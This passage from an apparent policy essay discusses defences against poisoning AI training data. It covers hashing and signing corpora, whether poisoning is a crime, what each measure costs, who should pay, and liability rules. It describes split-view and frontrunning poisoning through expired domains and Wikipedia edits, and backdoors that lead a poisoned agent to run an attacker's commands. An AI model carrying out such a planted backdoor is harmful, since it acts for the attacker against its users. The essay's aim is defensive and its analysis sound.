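The guidance that the NSA and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published in May 2025 comes much closer to describing a sealed corpus. Besides the append-only log already mentioned, it recommends hashing datasets to detect changes in storage and in transit. It also recommends that the original version carry a digital signature and that whoever makes a later change sign the revision. An employee who altered a file would then have to either sign the change or leave the file without a valid signature. The agencies recommend digital signatures that future quantum computers should not be able to forge, which makes sense for corpora that people may use for many years.

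Anyone taking in a dataset should check it for malicious material as far as possible, then sign it. Any poisoned data that the check misses will be signed too.

The agencies also advise buyers to "strongly consider" requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromises, and researchers have confirmed very few cases of web poisoning, a supplier could honestly sign such a certificate without ever having looked for poisoned data. Buyers would learn more from a certificate that described what the supplier had checked and how.

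The agencies' advice is voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that use AI. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, says only that defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review the advice. A government department could make the measures compulsory for its suppliers by writing them into contracts.

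The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, although the government wants it to become the basis of a global standard. The government distinguishes between what followers of the code "shall" do and what they "should" do. They "shall" analyse threats to their systems, and the analysis "should" cover data poisoning.

The code's most useful advice is that developers should document how they obtained public data, because they may discover poison only after training, if ever. The record should include each scraped page's address and collection time, so that a developer can check whether a reported attack reached its data. This record is close to the lot number for models described earlier. It lacks only a hash of each page, which would show which version the developer collected.

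NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that other bodies use as a common vocabulary. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, for example, lists the 2023 edition among its references. The taxonomy distinguishes poisoning meant to make a model worse at everything from poisoning aimed at particular inputs, and treats backdoors as a separate category. For web-scale datasets, it recommends that maintainers publish hashes and that anyone downloading the data verify them, but like the other guidance, it creates no legal duty.

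### When is poisoning a crime?

The main American, British and EU laws on computer crime date from 1986, 1990 and 2013, and none was written with training data in mind. They apply most clearly to poisoners who break into computers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization and damage what is there, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data. Someone who breaks into a maintainer's server, or rewrites a publisher's page with a stolen password, can therefore commit an offence even if no model trains on the altered data.

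The attacks that Carlini and colleagues described don't require breaking into a system. It is normally legal to buy an expired domain and choose what to serve from it, but not to hijack a domain that still belongs to someone else.

Wikipedia invites anyone to edit, so a frontrunning attacker can use an ordinary account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because his job entitled him to use the database. By the same reasoning, a person who adds falsehoods through their own Wikipedia account probably hasn't exceeded their access, even though they have broken the site's rules. It is less clear whether this reasoning covers a banned editor who returns under a new name.

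Publishing poison on one's own website is harder to classify. Another part of the American act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization by knowingly transmitting information, even if no one breaks in. A prosecutor could argue that a poisoned page damages the integrity of a corpus or a model. Intent is often difficult to prove, but Poison Fountain says on its website that it wants to damage machine intelligence.

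The defence would answer that the developer's crawler requested the page, and that the developer then chose to keep it and train on it. The request alone is not a complete answer, because a visitor's browser also requests the page that infects it with a virus. But a virus acts directly on the visitor's computer, while poisoned text does nothing until a developer trains a model on it. The defence would be stronger still if the publisher had used robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away.

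British law may be somewhat wider. The Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the reliability of data in a computer. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email doesn't extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A developer could similarly argue that it agreed to collect ordinary web pages but not text designed to plant a backdoor. No court seems to have decided whether either country's law applies to poisoned training data.

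Prosecutors could instead treat the poison as a falsehood, but laws against falsehoods are poorly suited to this. American courts protect many false statements as free speech. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 made it an offence to send a message one knows to be false in order to cause physical harm, or serious enough psychological harm, to its likely audience. That audience must be human, so the offence doesn't cover text written only for crawlers. Singapore's law is broader and covers knowingly false statements likely to harm public health or influence an election, among other things. A page of invented election news could break it whether or not the publisher had AI in mind. The random tokens of the gibberish experiment probably could not, because they contain no statement.

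Using a backdoor is much easier to prosecute than planting one. If a poisoned agent runs an attacker's command on a user's computer, the attacker has gained access without authorization, even if they published the poison lawfully. If they use the backdoor to steal money, they have also committed theft or fraud. The Federal Anti-Tampering Act went further for medicines by punishing the tampering itself, so prosecutors could bring charges before anyone took the medicine.

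### No rule requires a sealed corpus

The FDA made the company that packed the medicine responsible for its packaging and specified what the package had to achieve. None of these laws requires maintainers to publish a corpus in a form that lets developers detect later changes, which would be the nearest equivalent for data. A maintainer can legally distribute a list of five billion web addresses without hashes, and a developer can legally download the images at those addresses without checking them, at least until the developer uses them in a high-risk system.

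The EU could come closer to requiring signed manifests and hash checks without passing another law. Its standards bodies are still working out how companies can show that they meet Article 15, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If such a standard called for these measures, most companies would have a strong reason to adopt them. But the standard wouldn't apply to general-purpose models that nobody had built into a high-risk system, or require maintainers of public corpora to supply the hashes.

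## Who should pay for making poisoning detectable?

Drug companies could recover the few cents they spent on each tamper-evident seal by raising their prices. Maintainers of public corpora mostly can't do this because they give their data away, so someone else may have to pay for protection that only maintainers can provide.

Developers could pay from the revenue their models earn, and corpus maintainers could pay from donations. Publishers could pay to sign their own pages, users could pay through higher prices, and taxpayers through grants. Poisoners most deserve to pay, but investigators would have to find them first, and someone who attacks a model using a $10 domain name may have no assets worth seizing.

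### What maintainers earn, and what crawlers cost them

Common Crawl supplies training data to much of the AI industry on a small budget. It spent $170,140 in 2022 and $1,326,638 in 2024, when its income was $1,467,641, according to tax data in Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models that came out from 2019 to 2023. Developers had used filtered copies of Common Crawl's pages to train at least 64% of them.

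Until recently, AI developers gave almost nothing to Common Crawl. *Financing Common Crawl* reports that from 2007 to 2022 it had only two contributors: the foundation of its president, Gil Elbaz, which gave about $4 million, and Microsoft, which gave $155,000. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each, together 39% of the year's contributions, according to the Commoncrawl Foundation's tax return for that year, *Form 990-PF*. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind *Olmo 3*, gave $25,000.

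*Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), by Common Crawl's executive director, describes donations from AI companies and others as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 return unless those needs include storage, which Amazon provides through a sponsorship programme. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing ten petabytes would cost $2.4 million a year, more than Common Crawl spent in total in 2024.

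The Wikimedia Foundation is far richer, with a budget of $208.6 million and about 600 employees and contractors, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). But crawlers also cost it far more. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, published the foundation's finding that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. They accounted for only 35% of page views, according to Fines Schlumberger's *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (2026). Human readers mostly want popular articles, which nearby servers keep ready. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the foundation must fetch from its central data centres. The foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* adds that crawlers also download its bug tracker and code review pages.

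In May 2026, a service for searching Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, partly failed. The Wikimedia Foundation said heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). Wikimedia began limiting scrapers that spring, but by July it could stop only about 30% of abusive requests.

Some developers now pay for access to Wikipedia through Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service. In the year to June 2025, the service earned $8.3 million, or 4% of the foundation's revenue, and spent $4.4 million. It had 13 commercial customers, some of which were using a trial or paying in kind. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (January 2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners alongside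 Google. How much each company pays is undisclosed, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon are paying up for ‘enterprise’ access to Wikipedia*.

Customers mainly pay for speed and reliability under these contracts, but the contracts also show how customers could fund better checks. Enterprise's data now includes a score for how unreliable an article's references are. A developer could use that score to choose which articles to inspect for planted claims.

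### What each measure would cost

Computing hashes is almost free. Suppose one processor core costs 5 cents an hour and hashes 500 megabytes a second. For the 408 terabytes in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl, it would need

408,000,000 MB ÷ 500 MB per second = 816,000 seconds ≈ 227 hours

That comes to about $11. Staff time costs more, since somebody has to sign the lists, publish them and answer questions about mismatches. Common Crawl paid its chief technology officer $173,283 in 2024, so a tenth of such a person's time would cost about $17,000 a year, or 1.3% of the organisation's spending in 2024.

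Signing pages is the most expensive measure because so many publishers would have to act. At $500 a certificate, covering all 40.2 million hosts in the August crawl would cost $20 billion a year. If each owner had ten hosts and needed only one certificate, the cost would still be $2 billion a year.

Filters are cheap to run, but having people review what they flag is expensive. Paying reviewers $25 an hour to read the million documents flagged in the earlier example would cost about $420,000. Storing training records costs much less. A hundred checkpoints of a model with 13 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter, take up about 21 terabytes, which would cost $5,000 a year to store at the price assumed for Common Crawl.

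| Measure | Who has to act | Rough cost | Who bears the loss if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash lists | Maintainers publish them and developers check them | $11 of computing per crawl, plus about $17,000 a year for staff | Developers who download altered files, and their users |
| Snapshot delays | Wikimedia | Some engineering work and a day's wait | Developers who train on bad edits, and their users |
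| Signed pages | Publishers | $2 billion to $20 billion a year | Users, and publishers whose archived text somebody alters |
| Filtering and review | Maintainers or developers | About $420,000 to read a million flagged documents | Users and anyone else the model harms |
| Training records | Developers | About $5,000 a year for 100 checkpoints | Developers who have to retrain from scratch, and users of affected models that nobody can identify |

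If nobody acts, users bear much of the loss in every case, even though they can do the least to prevent it. Developers bear some of it too, because they have to repair the model and may lose customers. That gives them some reason to take precautions, but not enough, because they can ignore any harm they don't have to pay for.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose party *i* can spend *cᵢ* to lower the probability of a loss *L* by Δ*pᵢ*. The cheapest avoider is the party with the lowest value of

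*cᵢ* ÷ (Δ*pᵢ* × *L*)

which is the cost of preventing each dollar of expected harm.

In split-view poisoning, the maintainer looks like the cheapest avoider, since it already has the files and can hash them for a few dollars. But Δ*p* is zero unless the maintainer publishes the hashes and a developer checks them. The former owner of an expired domain could also have stopped the attack by renewing the name for about $10 a year, but a business that has closed won't keep paying, and a single hash list protects against the loss of thousands of domains.

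Wikimedia could protect all developers from frontrunning at once by delaying its snapshots. Developers could instead look up later corrections in the edit history, but each would repeat the same work. When the poison was on a page from the start, the developer is usually in the best position to act. Maintainers can filter the raw pages, but only the developer knows which pages went into the final mix and can test the finished model.

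No single group is therefore the cheapest avoider of every attack. Calabresi expected lawmakers to have trouble identifying the cheapest avoider, and suggested that in doubtful cases they charge whoever could most easily pay someone else to take the precaution. That points to developers, because a few dozen companies can bargain with a handful of maintainers, as the Enterprise contracts show, whereas the owners of 40 million hosts are too numerous to bargain with. If developers had to pay for the damage from altered downloads, one of them might well decide that a maintainer's hash lists were worth $17,000.

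Developers control what they train on, even though they don't control the web. They can refuse a corpus that has no hashes, just as a supermarket can refuse to stock unsealed medicine.

### Will developers pay voluntarily?

A published hash list is what economists call a public good. One developer's use of it takes nothing away from another's, and the maintainer can't keep it from those who didn't contribute. Suppose the protection costs *C* and is worth *bᵢ* to developer *i*. It is worth providing if

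*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *bₙ* > *C*

but a developer will pay for it alone only if its own *bᵢ* is greater than *C*. If 30 developers would each gain $50,000 from a review costing $420,000, the review is worth $1.5 million to them together, yet each has a reason to wait for somebody else to fund it.

This argument is less convincing for hash lists, because one large developer could fund them alone and still gain more than it spent. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl more than 14 times the estimated annual staff cost. Yet some maintainers released new datasets without hashes even after the warning from Carlini and colleagues. Lack of demand seems to explain the missing hashes better than lack of money does, since a developer who won't turn on a free check is unlikely to pay a maintainer to publish the hashes that such a check needs.

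Underfunding is a more serious problem for expensive shared work, such as reading flagged documents or searching old snapshots for known campaigns. A company that cleans its own copy of the web can also keep the result from its competitors. If ten developers each review a million flagged documents, together they spend $4.2 million on work that one team could do for $420,000.

The duplicated work has some value, because one team may find a poisoned page that another missed. If everyone relied on one cleaned corpus, they would all share its mistakes, and attackers would need to get past only one set of filters. A sensible compromise would be to share the findings, such as lists of poisoned pages and sites, while developers still chose their own filters.

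### Who profits, and who never agreed?

The simpler argument is about fairness: companies that earn money from free data should help keep it safe. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, has made a similar argument about server costs, saying that AI companies should pay their "fair share of the cost", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

The principle doesn't justify charging every developer equally. A university that releases a free model uses the same data as a commercial company but earns nothing from it. Charging by revenue or by spending on training would fit the principle better than charging by the amount of data used.

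Fairness also counts against making publishers pay. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) write in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that generative AI has broken an old exchange in which publishers provided content and online platforms gave them acknowledgement and visitors. In June 2026, US news publishers told Common Crawl to stop collecting their work and delete what it had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). It would be odd to charge these publishers for improving an archive they want their work removed from.

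Charging them could also make the data worse. More than 340 US news sites already block the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages with an annual income of about $27 million. Their publishers say they fear that AI companies will train on its copies. Fines Schlumberger notes that none of the publishers has produced evidence of this, and that the New York Times was blocking one of the archive's crawlers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The blocks deprive investigators of dated copies to compare with altered pages.

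Macpherson and Tumadóttir add that the most valuable content is the most likely to disappear from the open web. If careful publishers leave, fewer reliable pages compete with a poisoner's claims on the same subject.

Wikipedia's position is different because its licence already allows anyone to reuse the text, including for profit. It mainly complains about the cost of delivering pages and about credit. Publishers may also choose to sign their work for their own reasons, such as proving that an altered copy isn't theirs. A subsidy could encourage signing, but the fairness argument wouldn't justify forcing publishers to do it.

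### Suing the developer

Someone harmed by a backdoored model could sue the poisoner, the publisher of the poisoned page, the maintainer of the corpus or the developer of the model. The developer is usually the most promising defendant, since it supplied the model and is likely to have money. Common Crawl, which maintains a public corpus, had total assets of $1.5 million at the end of 2024, so one large judgment could close it without compensating many victims.

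Under fault-based liability, the victim has to show that the developer was careless. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in which failing to take a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss and *P* is how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of that loss. Suppose a backdoored agent could do $10 million of damage. A check that cost $20,000 would be worth running if it reduced the chance of that damage by at least 0.2 percentage points. Reading a million flagged documents would have to reduce it by 4.2 points to be worthwhile. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a court could more easily blame a developer for ignoring published hashes than for missing a well-hidden page.

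A developer that skips the check would not have a complete defence just because most other developers skip it too. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, the court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losses in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

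The main objection to fault-based liability is that victims will rarely be able to prove their case. They must show that poisoned data caused the harm and that a reasonable check would have prevented it, but the evidence is in the developer's private files. A developer might decide that keeping fewer records would make it safer from lawsuits. Courts could remove that advantage: if a developer failed to keep basic training records, they could presume that the missing records would have supported the victim.

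Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, and developers would have a reason to look for better protections than the usual ones. The judge in the Elsroth case refused to make companies pay for crimes they couldn't control. That objection is weaker when an attacker has altered a download, because the victim could point to a hash check that the developer had not turned on.

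The objection is stronger when no known filter would have caught the poison. The developer's only choices would then be to pay for the damage or stop using the open web. Making the developer pay would still spread the loss among its users but might do little to prevent the next attack.

European law is about to move closer to strict liability. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a defect in the product caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The company's liability to the victim isn't reduced if a third party, such as a poisoner, contributed to the damage.

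Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial losses. A developer can normally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, which might cover a new kind of backdoor. Maintainers face less risk of liability, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product and exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business.

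Both kinds of liability work only if victims discover what happened. If victims trace only one in 20 backdoor-caused injuries to the backdoor, a developer can expect to pay for 5% of the harm. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules have an advantage over lawsuits when the responsible party may escape being sued or couldn't pay the full damages. Poisoning often meets the first condition, and for small developers it meets the second too.

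### Safe harbours and insurance

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it has taken certain precautions. A similar law in Ohio has, since 2018, given companies a defence against some data breach claims if their security programme follows a recognised standard. For training data, the precautions might be verifying hashes, keeping training records and responding promptly to reports of poisoning. Developers would know in advance what the law expected, and even a developer that doubted the value of the checks would have a reason to switch them on.

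Critics could fairly object that developers would do only the listed checks. A hash check alone, for example, shouldn't excuse a developer that trained on a page poisoned from the start. Lawmakers could solve this by limiting the protection each check provides. Verifying hashes would protect a developer only against claims about files altered after the maintainer recorded the hashes. Claims about pages that were already poisoned would depend on how well the developer had filtered its data and tested its model.

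Insurance would let a developer exchange an uncertain loss for a yearly premium. Insurers could charge less to developers who verified their data, or refuse to cover those who didn't. That would give developers a reason to take precautions without new regulation.

Insurers have almost no confirmed poisoning cases from which to calculate a premium. Many losses could also occur at once. Suppose 100 insured developers each have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about one claim a year and will almost never see ten. If they all trained on the same corpus, there may instead be a 1% chance of 100 claims at once. Insurers can limit this risk by capping what they pay for any one corpus, but then victims or developers will bear the rest. Insurance is therefore more useful for encouraging routine checks than for covering a disaster.

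### Rules and government purchasing

A rule can require protection before anyone gets hurt. The most direct rule would make maintainers publish signed hashes. But maintainers earn nothing from their corpora, and a volunteer group that faced a fine for a missing signature would have good reason to take its dataset down.

It would be better to require commercial developers to verify the data they use and record the result. Maintainers would then get requests for hashes from their largest users, some of whom are also donors. Developers might respond by abandoning public corpora for private crawls, which outsiders can't inspect, so the rule should cover private crawls too. Hashing two billion pages costs about $11 in computing, so the hashing itself would hardly be a serious burden.

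Governments could also write the requirement into their own contracts, which is usually quicker than passing a law. This would directly affect only the models they buy, but a developer that sells the same model to everyone would have to keep records for the model all its customers use. Training a separate model to avoid the paperwork would cost far more. A stronger objection is that government contracts favour companies with staff who know how to win them. Officials could reduce that advantage by asking for a manifest in a standard format instead of a custom audit.

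Neither approach pays for work that benefits everyone, such as reviewing flagged pages or running a public log. A rule can make each developer check its own data, but it can't easily make one of them fund an investigation for the rest.

### A levy or public money

A levy would deal with this by making all large developers contribute to a shared fund. If the fund needed $5 million a year and the developers together spent $5 billion a year on computing for training, a levy of 0.1% of that spending would be enough. A developer that spent about $800,000 training the 13-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate would owe about $800, and one that spent $500 million would owe $500,000.

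A developer that trains mostly on licensed books could complain that it was paying to protect data it didn't use. Lawmakers could charge it less, although a fund for investigating poisoning would probably produce methods useful for other data too. Publishers might object that the levy rewarded maintainers who had copied their work without permission. Paying for hashes doesn't settle that dispute, and lawmakers shouldn't treat the levy as a licence.

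Maintainers might also become dependent on the companies that use their data. To protect its independence, Wikimedia caps Enterprise's income at 30% of the foundation's annual revenue. In 2023, donations from OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have put Common Crawl over a similar cap. Skrenta says that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes. But a compulsory levy distributed by an independent body would be safer than donations, because no company could threaten to withdraw its share.

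Taxpayers could fund the same work. Public logs and checks for smaller languages would help researchers, libraries and users who have no commercial sponsor, as well as AI companies. The usual objection is that taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, which is a good reason not to fund a company's private filtering. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a non-profit backed by France, DeepMind and Salesforce has $400 million committed to build free, public AI. One per cent of that would cover Common Crawl's 2024 spending three times over.

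Public money also carries political risks. A US congressional committee has demanded that Wikimedia identify certain editors, and a Trump administration official has inquired about its tax-exempt status. A maintainer that relied on annual grants would be more exposed to this kind of pressure. A fund could reduce the danger by paying only for technical services, under multi-year contracts that gave it no say over which pages a corpus included, but a government could still refuse to renew them.

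### Would the rules favour the largest companies?

A uniform cost burdens small developers most. If every model needed a $200,000 independent data audit, the audit would add 25% to the cost of an $800,000 model and 0.04% to that of a $500 million one. The labour costs of sealing medicines followed the same pattern.

Exempting small developers would leave a gap for attackers, much as unsealed capsules did after most brands had sealed theirs. Varying the duties makes more sense. Every commercial developer could check the hashes of a corpus it downloaded, because the check costs very little. Those with large revenues or many users would also need audits and extensive testing, since a backdoor in their models could harm the most people. A small developer might need the same scrutiny if its agents controlled dangerous equipment.

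Small publishers could suffer even if the rules didn't mention them. A developer that feared lawsuits might stop collecting pages from unfamiliar websites and instead license articles from a few large publishers. Small sites would disappear from its training data, and smaller developers might not be able to afford the same licences. Macpherson and Tumadóttir warn that powerful technology companies are already locking up data through exclusive agreements.

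A safe harbour that covered unsigned pages, provided the developer recorded and inspected them, would reduce the pressure to exclude small sites. But strict liability for poison that nobody could reasonably have found would still give developers a reason to avoid those sites. It would probably be fairest to apply strict liability to files altered after a maintainer had published their hashes, and fault-based liability to pages that were poisoned from the start. Developers would be liable for skipping an easy and effective check, without having to guarantee the honesty of every website they use.
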